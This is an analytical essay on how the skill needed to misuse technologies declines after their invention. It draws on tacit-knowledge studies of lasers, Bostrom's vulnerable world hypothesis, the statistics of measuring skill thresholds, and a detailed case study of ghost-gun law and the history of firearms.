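# How the skill needed to misuse a technology declines after its invention

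## The skill to invent, the skill to copy and the skill to misuse

Inventing a technology usually takes rare expertise, and using it afterwards usually takes much less. This difference matters for technologies that can do serious harm, because the number of people able to cause that harm depends almost entirely on how much skill misuse takes now, rather than how much invention took. Arms control specialists have argued since the 1980s about how fast the skill needed for misuse falls, a process they call deskilling. Companies that release artificial intelligence (AI) models now have to judge this too.

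The laser is a harmless example. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) quotes a physicist whose laboratory regularly built helium-neon lasers, an early type, as staff projects. Lining one up took so much patience that the physicist wondered how the inventor had ever got it to work. "Once you know it will go you can do it," the physicist added. By the mid-1970s some American supermarkets had helium-neon lasers in their checkouts, and cashiers who had never studied optics used them all day.

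A remark such as "lasers became easy" conflates several skills. The inventor needed creation skill, the expertise to invent a technology or make it work for the first time, and did not know whether a laser was possible. A laboratory copying the laser from a description at least knows that it can work, and a cashier using a laser scanner only operates a finished product. The skill that matters for safety is a fourth one, misuse skill, which is the expertise needed to cause a stated harm with a technology that already exists.

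The skill needed to misuse a technology can differ greatly from the skill needed to operate it. Wrecking a car takes less skill than driving it well. In other fields, misuse takes far more than possession. The weapons specialist Tucker, in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, pointed out that turning a dangerous microbe into a weapon takes further work and other kinds of expertise. Sometimes only the use is new. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 built nothing, and Stiles (2023), in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People*, cites their attack as an unprecedented use of a machine that had existed for decades.

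How far skill seems to have fallen therefore depends on which two people are compared. The inventor of the laser needed vastly more skill than the cashier, but only modestly more than a physicist who copies the device from a journal, and that difference may be mostly patience and confidence. The term skill gap refers only to the difference between creation skill and misuse skill at a given date, on one stated measure. A wide gap is not in itself evidence of deskilling, which is a fall over time in the skill a single task requires. The checkout laser, for example, was about as easy to operate in its first week as it ever became.

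Both ideas need a measure of how much skill a task takes. The skill threshold is the least skill a person needs for a given chance of success at a given task, with the help available at the time. For example, a person needs very little skill to bake one edible loaf in several attempts, but needs practice to bake a good loaf nine times in ten. A recipe lowers the threshold, a baker standing by to help lowers it further, and a bread machine lowers it further still, even if the cook learns nothing. A claim that a beginner can bake bread is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how good the loaf must be, how often the beginner must succeed and what help is available.

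Even a machine does not reduce the skill needed to zero. Collins has argued that using a bread machine with a manual still takes know-how that the manual leaves out (cited in Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014, *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*).

### What instructions leave out

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down, as a recipe or a laboratory protocol, and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) quotes his summary of it: "we can know more than we can tell."

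In the early 1970s Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser. The journals described it well, but nobody who worked only from the written articles succeeded, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Their devices looked like lasers but would not lase. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode, but not how close together the two must be. People working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the electrode too long and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too. Collins's book-length account of the study adds that a go-between who had never built the laser could not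 pass the skill on, and that even a successful builder's willing help sometimes failed.

These were trained physicists with proper equipment. They also had a clear sign of success, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins found that the builders of early gravitational-wave detectors had no such sign and were still arguing about what a working detector ought to show. Learning by trial and error is much harder without a clear sign of success.

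It would be easy to take too much from the laser study. The missing detail fits in one sentence, and Collins has since published it in an interview. Know-how of this sort holds people back only until somebody notices it and writes it down, which is one reason why writers on biological weapons divide tacit knowledge into three kinds. The division comes from Revill and Jefferson, who adapted it from Collins:

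- Weak tacit knowledge could go into words, but nobody has put it there, because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it is impractical. The length of the laser's wire belongs here.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do and the owner cannot fully describe, as in riding a bicycle. People get it by trial and error or by working beside someone who has it.
- Communal tacit knowledge arises among specialists who work together, and no single member of the team holds all of it.

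Revill and Jefferson think that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge seems the most vulnerable, since a video or a conversation can convey much of it. But a skill threshold can also rise, because the other kinds of tacit knowledge can be lost. Personal know-how fades without practice, according to Tucker, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team splits up.

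Collins's sapphire case shows how much even experts can benefit from help. A group at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in a sapphire crystal die away extremely slowly, with a quality factor (a measure of that slowness) of up to 4 × 10⁸. For about twenty years nobody outside Moscow got above roughly 5 × 10⁷. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. In June 1999, after one more week together, the group measured a value above 10⁸. Some of what the visitor taught them was easy to put into words, such as hanging the crystal on a shorter thread and not waiting for the best vacuum on every trial run. The rest was closer to temperament, as the Glasgow group had been accepting a disappointing figure after a morning's work, while the visitor would go on making tiny adjustments for days. The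 comparison is imperfect because a crystal on which they had practised for three weeks turned out to be a poor specimen. But a member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the group had evidently learned something from the visitor.

Procedures like this eventually become routine, and Collins gives four ways this happens. People meet and tell each other things they hadn't thought to mention before. Science advances, and anyone can then read about details that nobody had noticed. Know-how spreads through a profession while remaining tacit. Or somebody builds the whole procedure into a "turnkey" device that works when the user switches it on.

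The turnkey device probably matters most for misuse. The other routes produce more skilled people, which takes time, whereas a turnkey device builds the skill into the product, so its users don't need to acquire it. Jefferson and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with an analogy from a workshop they held. Manufacturers assemble aircraft from many standard, well-understood parts, but an ordinary member of the public still cannot build one and make it fly. How far biology has moved in this direction has long been disputed.

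### The strong claim

Some writers go further and suggest that deskilling is general and steady, and that it ends in catastrophe. The best-known version is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by a point every year and a half. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* takes its title from Yudkowsky's name for the line, and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek reference to Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder who predicted in 1965 how the number of transistors on a chip would grow. But people have also used the line seriously, as in the forum post *The mind-killer*, which quotes it to support the view that faster computing mostly benefits those who create risks.

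Read literally, the line implies that each equal drop in the IQ threshold puts far more people above it than the drop before. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and at one point every 18 months the threshold takes 22.5 years to fall 15 points. Suppose it began at 160. On a normal curve, about one person in 32,000 scores that high, or some 250,000 people in a world of eight billion. At 145 the number is nearly 11 million, and at 130 it is about 180 million. The starting point is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it and would hold for any skill that is rare at the top and common in the middle.

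The line is no use as a measurement. IQ is a poor stand-in for skill, because people don't learn to hang a sapphire crystal by doing well on a test. "Destroy the world" is also not a task with a known chance of success, and the line doesn't specify what help the person has.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had also found a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a few common objects. The method would not stay secret for long, because other people would have the same idea, and it would soon be within reach of "any STEM student with an inventive mindset." Governments might ban the objects and search homes for them, but many cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that a technology is so destructive and so easy to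 use that the few people willing to use it make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the world's population dead, or world output down by more than half for over a decade. The more a single incident destroys, the less easy the technology has to be to use for it to create such a vulnerability.

The "easy nukes" story makes such a technology conceivable but gives no evidence that one exists. Bostrom treats its existence as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there is no such technology. Robin Hanson noted in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that readers might easily mistake one claim for the other. Bostrom's paper does not say that the world is vulnerable, but it appeared when many people in the technology business were saying that the world was becoming so.

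Yudkowsky's line and Bostrom's hypothesis need different evidence. Yudkowsky's line describes a trend, so testing it requires measuring the skill needed to cause a specified harm at several dates, for several technologies, including those that don't fit the trend. One technology that became easy to misuse would not confirm the trend, but a few that stayed hard to misuse would be strong evidence against it. Bostrom's hypothesis needs only one exception, so no record of technologies that stayed hard to misuse could refute it, though a long record might make an exception look less likely.

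In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the one that produced radar and nuclear weapons, scientific or military elites can restrict a technology because it requires heavy investment, is difficult to develop and is classified. In an open revolution, the technology spreads through ordinary commerce to hobbyists and consumers as well as professionals. Cronin puts dynamite and today's digital technologies in the open group. Technologies from closed revolutions can still spread widely. Stiles reports that Cronin counts the AK-47 rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in 1949, as the product of a closed revolution, and it became the most widely distributed firearm in history.

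Cronin's distinction is mainly about who can get a technology, not how much skill it takes to use. Access and required skill often change together, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. If attacks increase after a weapon goes on sale, the weapon may have become easier to use, or people who already had the skill to use it may have become able to buy it.

### What stops people besides skill

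Lowering the skill needed to misuse a technology makes harm more likely only if a lack of skill was holding somebody back. For nuclear weapons, the main obstacle has been getting the material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce, and Bostrom's story depends on removing that obstacle. Lack of money can also be an obstacle. Tucker quotes the biochemist Andrew Ellington, who thought that only the richest amateurs would be able to afford the laboratory infrastructure for engineering DNA.

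Access can matter more than the skill to invent or copy. Investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. Marris and colleagues cite this case to argue against policies that address threats only from outside legitimate institutions. Deskilling played no part in it, since the suspect already had professional training and access to a professional laboratory.

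Organisation is harder to see from outside. When a project needs several kinds of specialist, hiring them is not enough, because somebody also has to get them working together and learning from one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes tend to do this badly because the steps they take to avoid detection also hinder learning. Tucker judges that states generally manage such teams better than terrorist groups do.

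Misuse also requires intent. Bostrom's argument relies on an "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Nobody knows how many there are. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is willing to cause some terrible harm, one in a thousand is able to, and the two traits are unrelated. In a world of eight billion, eight people would be both willing and able. If everyone were able, there would be eight thousand, with no change in anybody's motives. The traits may well be related, in either direction. Long training might screen out some dangerous people, but it might also give one of them the means, as the anthrax case suggests.

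## Choosing a measure of the skill needed

Nobody can observe a skill threshold directly, so analysts infer it from measures such as months of training, the time a task takes, the number of successful attempts, prices, experts' opinions and the results of experiments. Because each of these also reflects something besides skill, analysts who choose different measures can disagree about whether a technology has become easier to misuse.

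### Training time

The most familiar measure is how long a beginner takes to become competent. Its main advantage is that it counts the practice needed to gain tacit knowledge. An analyst needs to know when each learner started, when each first passed a fixed test, and how many gave up. Leaving out those who gave up makes the skill look quicker to acquire than it is.

Published figures for training time are usually course lengths, which institutions set for their own reasons. Under the usual US rules, a private pilot needs at least 40 hours of flying time, and most students take longer. Raising the minimum to 50 hours would not make flying any harder. Courses also teach people to do a job safely and repeatedly, so someone who wants to cause harm once may need only part of a course, or may need a skill that no course covers.

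### A timed test: when a kit is "readily" a gun

In a timed test, an examiner gives a person a task and a set of tools, and records whether the person finishes and how long it takes. The result is easy to understand, and other examiners can repeat the test. But the result holds only for that person, those tools and that task, and people who quote the time tend to leave out these details.

US gun law provides a well-documented example, though one developed to decide what counts as a firearm. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearm makers and dealers to hold licences, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds. It also requires makers to stamp serial numbers on their guns. The Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile, as well as the frame or receiver, a gun's main structural part. Companies later began selling kits of parts for buyers to finish at home,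 and some argued that the Act did not apply. Guns made this way are called "ghost guns" because they usually have no serial number. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces the Act, adopted a rule that extended it to kits and partly finished frames that a buyer could readily complete.

Under the rule, a buyer can "readily" finish a gun if the work is reasonably fast and simple, even if a faster or simpler way exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). ATF considers eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, parts (whether the buyer needs more, and how easy they are to get), expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the work might ruin it). Only expertise is skill in the narrow sense. Equipment, parts and expense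 mostly measure resources, while time and ease depend on who does the work.

Kit makers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, and lower courts agreed that the Act did not cover any kits. The US Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on an ATF test of one pistol kit, in which a person who had never encountered the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and publicly available videos.

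To decide whether 21 minutes was quick enough, the majority compared the kit with starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events and which the Act expressly includes. A starter gun normally cannot fire bullets and isn't designed to, so Congress must have thought that people could readily convert one. In 2006 an appeals court had described a person without specialised knowledge doing so in less than an hour. Assembling the kit took no more time, effort, expertise or specialised equipment than that, so the kit met the test too.

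The majority also had to show that an unfinished kit could be a "weapon". Gorsuch argued that people often call a manufactured thing by its name before it is finished, as when they call an unassembled IKEA kit a table. The same reasoning covered a partly finished frame that, according to the court record, a novice could complete within minutes. Gorsuch accepted that some kits might be too incomplete or too hard to finish to qualify, and compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court did not have to decide which kits those were, because it treated the lawsuit as a facial challenge, a claim that the rule conflicts with the Act in every application. One kit that plainly qualified was enough to defeat that claim.

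Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that a kit is not a weapon because no one can fight with it until it has been made into a gun. He read starter guns as an exception that Congress named, which does not extend the word "weapon" to other unfinished objects. Starter guns and dismantled rifles also normally have working frames, which the kits lack. He added that the words "readily be converted" appear in the Act's clause on weapons but not in its clause on frames. He feared that the majority's logic would let ATF treat ordinary semiautomatic rifles as unfinished machine guns, though the government denied that it would. He also thought the facial standard far too generous to agencies, since a definition that was much too broad could survive by being right about one object.

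Justice Samuel Alito's dissent was narrower. He agreed that the rule was consistent with the Act for the two products the majority discussed, and he would have joined the majority if he had been satisfied that the facial standard was the right one. But the parties had barely argued that point, and he wanted them to do so first.

Anyone measuring a skill threshold has to count tools and instructions as help. The rule lets ATF consider those that come with an unfinished part, so one of two identical pieces of metal can be a firearm and the other not. Thomas found this absurd, because a tool in the box does not change what the metal is. His objection is serious as a reading of the word "receiver", and the majority left the issue for another case.

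The rule sets no fixed line, and in August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that it was unconstitutionally vague and violated the right to bear arms. The Supreme Court had not decided either question. O'Connor wrote that applying the rule's eight factors came down to "guesswork and intuition", according to The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*. Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that the order protects only the plaintiffs, and only for some of one company's products.

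Whether or not this criticism is right as law, it shows a weakness in the list as a measure, which is that its factors have no weights. The majority didn't need weights because the kit was no harder than the starter gun on any of the points it compared. But if one product is quicker to finish and needs more expensive equipment, someone has to decide how many minutes of work count the same as a thousand dollars of equipment. Earlier court cases are little help. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The ATF Moves To Unilaterally Define What a Gun Is* complains that the cases ATF cited put the line between eight hours in a machine shop and a master gunsmith with tens of thousands of dollars' worth of specialised equipment.

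The 21-minute result was good evidence on the question before the Court, which was whether any kit qualified, but it is much weaker evidence about skill in general. The opinion describes the tester only as new to this kit, which could be true of a gunsmith, and there was only one reported run. If only one person in twenty could finish the kit, an examiner who picked somebody at random would still see a success one time in twenty. A single success therefore cannot rule out a success rate as low as 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten successes by ten people picked at random would rule out any rate below about 74 per cent.

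### Successes, attempts and the missing denominator

A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. It suits the idea of a skill threshold well, since a threshold includes a chance of success, and it can use data on people with real motives in real conditions. But it requires a complete list of attempts, which nobody has for serious crimes. Often an analyst has only the successes and treats a rise in their number as a sign that the task has become easier. The invented figures below show how that inference can be wrong.

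| Invented case | People who try | Share who succeed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Tenth year, if more people try | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Tenth year, if the task gets easier | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

Successful attacks could rise tenfold by the tenth year after a technology's invention because the attacks take less skill, or because ten times as many equally skilled people attempt them. In the second case, the skill threshold has not changed. Distinguishing the two cases requires a count of attempts, which nobody has.

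Counts of ghost guns also fail to isolate the skill needed to make them. In a 2023 declaration that the Justice Department filed in court, ATF assistant director Matthew Varisco reported that law enforcement agencies had sent ATF 1,629 suspected unserialised guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021. The rise could mean that home assembly had become easier, but it could also mean that companies had sold more kits, that each builder had made more guns, or that police had started to send in guns they used to ignore. Nobody counted the buyers who gave up halfway. The Supreme Court attributed criminals' interest in kits largely to companies selling them without background checks or serial numbers, which concerns access rather than skill.

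Even the numerator is uncertain. Varisco thought the true number of home-made guns at crime scenes was probably far higher than the traces suggested, because some police departments record them as factory-made and others see no point in tracing a gun with no markings.

Failures are harder still to find. A person who fails in private has good reason to keep quiet and may leave nothing for others to notice. In the first year of the table, 990 people fail. If 40 of those failures become known, an analyst sees 10 successes in 50 attempts and reports a success rate of 20 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent. If the police then look harder and learn of 90 failures, the reported rate drops to 10 per cent, although only the records have changed. When successes go undetected, the reported rate can instead be too low. Arrests also complicate the count, because someone the police stop early has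 not shown whether they had the skill to finish.

A complete record could still mislead, because an easier task attracts less skilled people. Suppose 100 specialists attempt something and half succeed. A new tool then raises the specialists' success rate to 80 per cent and the beginners' rate from zero to 20 per cent. If 400 beginners join the 100 specialists, 160 of the 500 succeed. The overall rate has fallen from 50 to 32 per cent, even though the task has become easier for everybody. An analyst can avoid concluding that the task became harder by comparing people with similar training at each date, if the records include people's training.

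### Price, and the difference between cheap and easy

People who lack a skill can sometimes hire someone who has it or buy a product that does the work. The price shows how much money it takes to replace the skill, which training time does not show. Measuring how the price changes requires records of actual sales of the same thing at several dates, adjusted for inflation. Advertised prices are a poor substitute, especially in illegal markets, where some sellers take the money without delivering anything and others are undercover police.

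A price can fall because wages fell, sellers began to compete or the risk of arrest declined, and none of these makes the work easier. If pianos halve in price, more people can own one, but learning to play takes just as long. A price can also rise as the skill needed falls. A car with an automatic gearbox is easier to drive than the same car with a manual one, but has often cost more.

Accounts of deskilling often mix cost with skill. In an explanation the Supreme Court repeated, ATF said that in 1968 the milling equipment, materials and designs were "far too expensive" for individuals to make guns practically or reliably, and that 3D printing and reinforced polymers later changed that. As written, this is mainly a claim about cost. The skill needed may have fallen too, but showing that would take different evidence, such as how often beginners succeeded with the old equipment and with the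 new.

A fall in cost helps skilled people with little money, like the amateur biologists who could not afford a laboratory, while a fall in the skill required helps rich people with no training. Both changes happen together when help itself becomes cheaper, as with lessons or a turnkey device. An analyst should therefore state a person's budget and treat it as part of the help available, since a beginner with a million dollars may face a very different skill threshold from a beginner with a hundred.

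### Expert ratings

Some tasks are too dangerous to test and too rare to count, which leaves little besides expert judgement. Several experts need to assess exactly the same task separately, and their answers need a definite meaning. An estimate that 5 out of 100 people with a given training would succeed within a year is specific enough to be wrong. "Moderately difficult" is too vague for that, and its meaning could be different ten years later.

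Experts may misjudge difficulty in either direction. They have often forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, so they can underestimate how much one would struggle. Collins's laser builders sometimes failed to pass on a skill even when they were trying to help, and people who cannot tell what a learner is missing may also misjudge how much it matters. But experts who remember how hard a technology was to invent may overestimate how hard it is to copy. Their agreement is only modest evidence that they are right if they all trained in the same few laboratories or read the same reports.

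### A randomised comparison

In a randomised comparison, researchers recruit similar people and randomly choose which of them get a particular form of help. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a difference in success too large to be luck is probably due to the help. This is the best available way to isolate the effect of the help, and researchers now use it to test AI assistance in laboratory work.

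A trial needs many participants to detect whether help makes beginners more likely to succeed. Suppose that 10 per cent of beginners succeed without the help and 20 per cent succeed with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 200 people in each group. With 20 in each, they would expect two successes against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore does not show that the help is useless.

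The result also measures the difference between groups rather than the level of skill a task requires. Help that doubles beginners' success rate from 1 to 2 per cent still leaves most of them failing, while help that doubles it from 40 to 80 per cent means that most succeed. Volunteers may be less persistent than people with a serious motive, and researchers have to replace a dangerous task with a safe one that may be easier or harder. The method is almost no use for studying history, because researchers could give one group today's tools and another the tools of 1970, but they could not recruit the beginners of 1970, who had grown up without computers.

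### What to write down before drawing a curve

Plotting the decline in required skill takes at least two measurements of the same thing. An analyst should record five details for each measurement, and the 21-minute test shows how easily some of them are left out.

- **Task.** In the ATF test it was to produce a gun from one particular kit, which does not include shooting accurately or harming anybody. The starter gun's hour and the kit's 21 minutes are not two points on a curve, because the work was different.
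- **Actor.** The person's training and experience matter more than a label such as "beginner". The opinion reveals only that the tester was new to the kit.
- **Help available.** This covers tools, instructions, advice, money and any work that a manufacturer has already done. The tester had common tools, public videos and a kit that contained all the necessary parts.
- **Chance of success.** One person succeeded in one reported run, so the chance is unknown. The analyst should fix a level, such as one in two, and ask at each date how much skill a person needs to reach it.
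- **Date.** This means when the test or attempt took place, which can be years before anybody publishes it. The Court decided the case in March 2025, and its opinion does not date the test.

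## Firearms: learning to shoot and learning to make a gun

Firearms have existed long enough to show how skill requirements change over centuries. The skill needed to use a gun and the skill needed to make one declined at different times. Guns became easier to use over about three hundred years, while gunmaking remained a job for specialists. Making a gun at home became much easier only in the past fifteen years or so, mainly because companies began selling almost-finished parts.

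### Did muskets replace bows because they were easier to learn?

People often say that an archer needed years of training, but any peasant could learn to fire a musket in a few hours. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers*, an article on the hobbyist history site Bow vs. Musket, traces this idea to the historian Michael Roberts, who argued in the 1950s that a military revolution had transformed European warfare. The later historian David Eltis summarises Roberts as saying that the bow was the better weapon in the sixteenth century, but firearms made training simpler and cheaper. On this account, the musket is an early case of deskilling, in which armies accepted a worse weapon because more people could use it.

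Eltis rejected the claim. Even sixteenth-century writers who doubted that guns were better than bows thought guns needed experienced users, and Eltis found none who argued that guns required less training. Lindsay Boynton, a historian of the Elizabethan militia, called the argument "specious" and pointed out that militia training was becoming more thorough at the time.

The danger of the early musket explains much of this. Its user handled gunpowder while holding a burning cord. The soldier and writer Robert Barret warned in 1598 that unskilled men might do themselves more harm than good. During a skirmish at the siege of Leith, a poorly trained man scooped up powder with his cord still lit, and the explosion caused more casualties than the fighting. Barret wanted to keep firearms for trained men and leave bows to everyone else.

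Training was expensive too. In 1567 the English government considered and then abandoned a plan to train 4,000 men with the harquebus, an early long gun. It would have cost £16,656 a year, which is a little over £4 a man, or about 125 days' pay at the ordinary wage of eight pence a day.

But most of the "untrained" men to whom Barret would have given bows could already shoot, because English law had long required men to practise archery on Sundays and holidays, at no cost to the Crown. Musketeers looked expensive partly because the state had to pay for their practice. The article also concedes that a musket is far easier to aim than a bow and takes much less strength. According to a reader's comment below it, the Elizabethan soldier Humfrey Barwick claimed to have matched the best archers in England after a few months with a gun. If the comment is right, his claim supports at least part of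 Roberts's argument.

Musketeers also had to learn to load in a fixed order, keep a safe distance from one another and move in formation with pikemen. Barwick thought pikemen would be better trained in six days than musketeers in sixty. Someone who wanted to shoot one person at close range needed only a small part of a musketeer's training. A complete beginner would probably have learned to hit a nearby target sooner with a musket than with a heavy bow, even though Roberts was probably wrong about why armies changed weapons.

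The spread of a weapon may also have little to do with how hard it is to learn. In *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, Allen and Leeson (2015) argue that only England relied on the longbow, the best missile weapon in medieval Europe, because rulers elsewhere feared rebellion. France and Scotland kept the inferior crossbow. A ruler who adopted the longbow had to train large numbers of people to use it, and because the weapon was cheap and easy to make, a noble who wanted the throne could easily arm those people and raise an army. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was politically stable enough to take that risk.

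Allen and Leeson support the theory by comparing political stability, wealth and reliance on missile weapons across countries and over time. Their comparison covers only a few kingdoms, and England was only relatively stable, having deposed kings in 1327 and 1399. Because the theory is about crossbows, it cannot settle the argument about muskets. If it is right, though, some rulers rejected the better weapon because too many of their subjects could have used it, so a weapon's popularity with governments is poor evidence of how easy it is to use.

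### What the shooter no longer has to do

Printed drill manuals were an early aid for musketeers. Jacob de Gheyn's *The Exercise of Armes*, first published in 1607, shows step by step, in 117 drawings, how to handle the musket, the pike and a lighter gun called the caliver. The drawings put weak tacit knowledge on paper, so a company with no veterans could at least find out the right order of movements. Recruits still had to practise until they could make the movements without thinking.

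Changes to the gun itself did more to reduce the skill needed to shoot. A soldier with a matchlock, a musket fired with a burning cord, went through some 32 steps while keeping the cord under control (Hoffman, 2011, *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*). The flintlock, which spread from the middle of the seventeenth century, made its own spark, so it needed no cord.

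Hoffman estimates that successful fire in the French army rose from 0.2 shots a minute per infantryman in about 1600 to 2 shots in about 1750. Guns per infantryman rose from 0.4 to 1 as armies got rid of their pikemen, which accounts for a factor of 2.5 in this tenfold rise. The remaining factor of four came from changes in the guns and in how soldiers loaded them, as misfires fell from a half to a third of shots and the rate of fire rose from one shot a minute to three. Neither factor measures the skill threshold, because a better gun can let a drilled soldier fire faster without shortening the drill.

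Later inventions moved more of the shooter's work into the factory. Paper cartridges had already spared soldiers from measuring out powder. The self-contained metal cartridge, which spread in the nineteenth century, combined the bullet, powder and primer, so the shooter no longer had to load them separately in the right order. Repeating guns then mechanically brought up the next cartridge, so a shooter who missed could try again without reloading.

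The AK-47 also reloads itself, and it has a reputation for working despite dirt and neglect, so its user needs to know less about both loading and maintenance. Communist governments made it in huge numbers and supplied it to their allies, so its enormous spread is weaker evidence that it is easy to use than it seems.

This account of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries relies on how the guns work rather than on timed tests of beginners. It also covers loading and upkeep much better than shooting. Sights and more accurate barrels help, but hitting a distant or moving target still takes practice.

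### From the blacksmith to the kit

Gunmaking was not an especially rare skill at first. Hoffman notes that village blacksmiths in seventeenth-century England had no trouble making matchlocks. They were skilled workers, however, and English law had required seven years' apprenticeship for such trades since 1563. That figure is a legal minimum for the trade, not an estimate of how long it took to learn to make one gun. Flintlocks took more skill to make than matchlocks, so the flintlock seems to have made shooting easier while raising the skill needed to make a gun.

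Guns also became cheaper, but that does not by itself show that making them took less skill. A workshop can produce more from the same labour and materials while its gunsmiths remain just as skilled. Hoffman estimates that productivity in English pistol-making grew about 1.1 per cent a year faster than in spade-making between 1556 and 1706. That is a roughly fivefold relative gain, although the estimate uses only 12 pistol prices.

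Interchangeable parts changed who needed skill to make a gun. A traditional gunsmith filed each part until it fitted the others. In a 1785 letter, Thomas Jefferson, then US minister to France, described putting together several musket locks (firing mechanisms) in a Paris workshop from parts picked at random. American government armouries got the method working on a large scale during the first half of the nineteenth century. Assemblers then needed much less skill, but only because toolmakers and machinists had learned to make parts accurately enough to fit without filing. This did not make it easier for someone outside the factory to make a gun.

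Parts kits leave the buyer to assemble the gun. Amateurs had built guns before, but generally from regulated parts that carried serial numbers and required a background check. Companies then started selling unfinished parts designed for untrained amateurs to complete, according to the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024). One seller described the work as easy for "anyone even moderately handy." Sellers have a commercial interest in saying so, but in the test cited in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, one person new to a kit finished it in 21 minutes.

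A 3D printer can do some of the shaping of gun parts that used to require a craftsman. In *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns*, Dass (2025) argues that the technical threshold is falling rapidly as newer designs require less assembly. This is plausible, but Dass infers it from the designs rather than from the share of beginners who succeed. One case in the article suggests otherwise. A 17-year-old in Singapore who planned to attack mosques considered printing a gun after an American gun maker suggested it, but gave up the idea because of "cost and technical issues."

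### What the recovery counts show

The best official figures on home-made guns are counts of those that police recover. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives national counts up to 2023. The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) gives counts up to 2025 for California, where police recover more home-made guns than in any other state.

| Year | US: suspected privately made firearms traced (ATF) | California: crime guns without serial numbers | California: crime guns with serial numbers |
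|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | 1,950 | 44,145 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 3,369 | 42,822 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 13,251 | 47,221 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 10,603 | 46,978 |
| 2025 | – | 8,877 | 46,288 |

The columns measure slightly different things. California's figures for guns without serial numbers include factory-made guns that had their numbers removed or were made before federal law required one. Using a narrower definition, the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention counted 3 ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. ATF's figures include machine-gun parts and devices that modify a gun, which together made up about one in nine of the items in 2022 and 2023.

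California's recent decline is more informative than the earlier rise because people there had not lost the skill to assemble a kit. Between 2021 and 2025, recoveries of guns without serial numbers fell by 33 per cent, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 2 per cent. The state had passed strict laws and sued the companies that sold kits, and the federal rule took effect in August 2022. The obvious explanation is that kits became harder to buy, which suggests that the counts follow access at least as closely as skill.

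Outside California, by contrast, average yearly recoveries rose from 3,421 in 2017–2021 to 16,799 in 2022–2023. ATF attributes the rise to more guns and to police getting better at recognising them. In New York City, however, recoveries fell from 436 in 2022 to 400 in 2023 (The Trace, 2024).

Sales figures partly supply the missing denominator. Court documents indicate that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into California in about six years, while police there recovered 37,064 ghost guns of all makes from 2018 to 2023. The periods may not match, so dividing one number by the other would not give a meaningful rate. Police evidently never recovered most of the kits, but the figures do not show how many buyers finished them.

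### Printed guns

The vast majority of the 92,702 suspected home-made guns that US police recovered from 2017 to 2023 were made from kits rather than printed, according to The Trace (2025). Evidence on printed guns is much thinner and comes largely from arrests and news reports. In *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024) examined 186 cases, mostly in North America, Europe and Oceania, and found a marked rise since 2021. Dass collected 325 cases worldwide from 2013 to August 2025, but warns that more media coverage may explain part of the growth.

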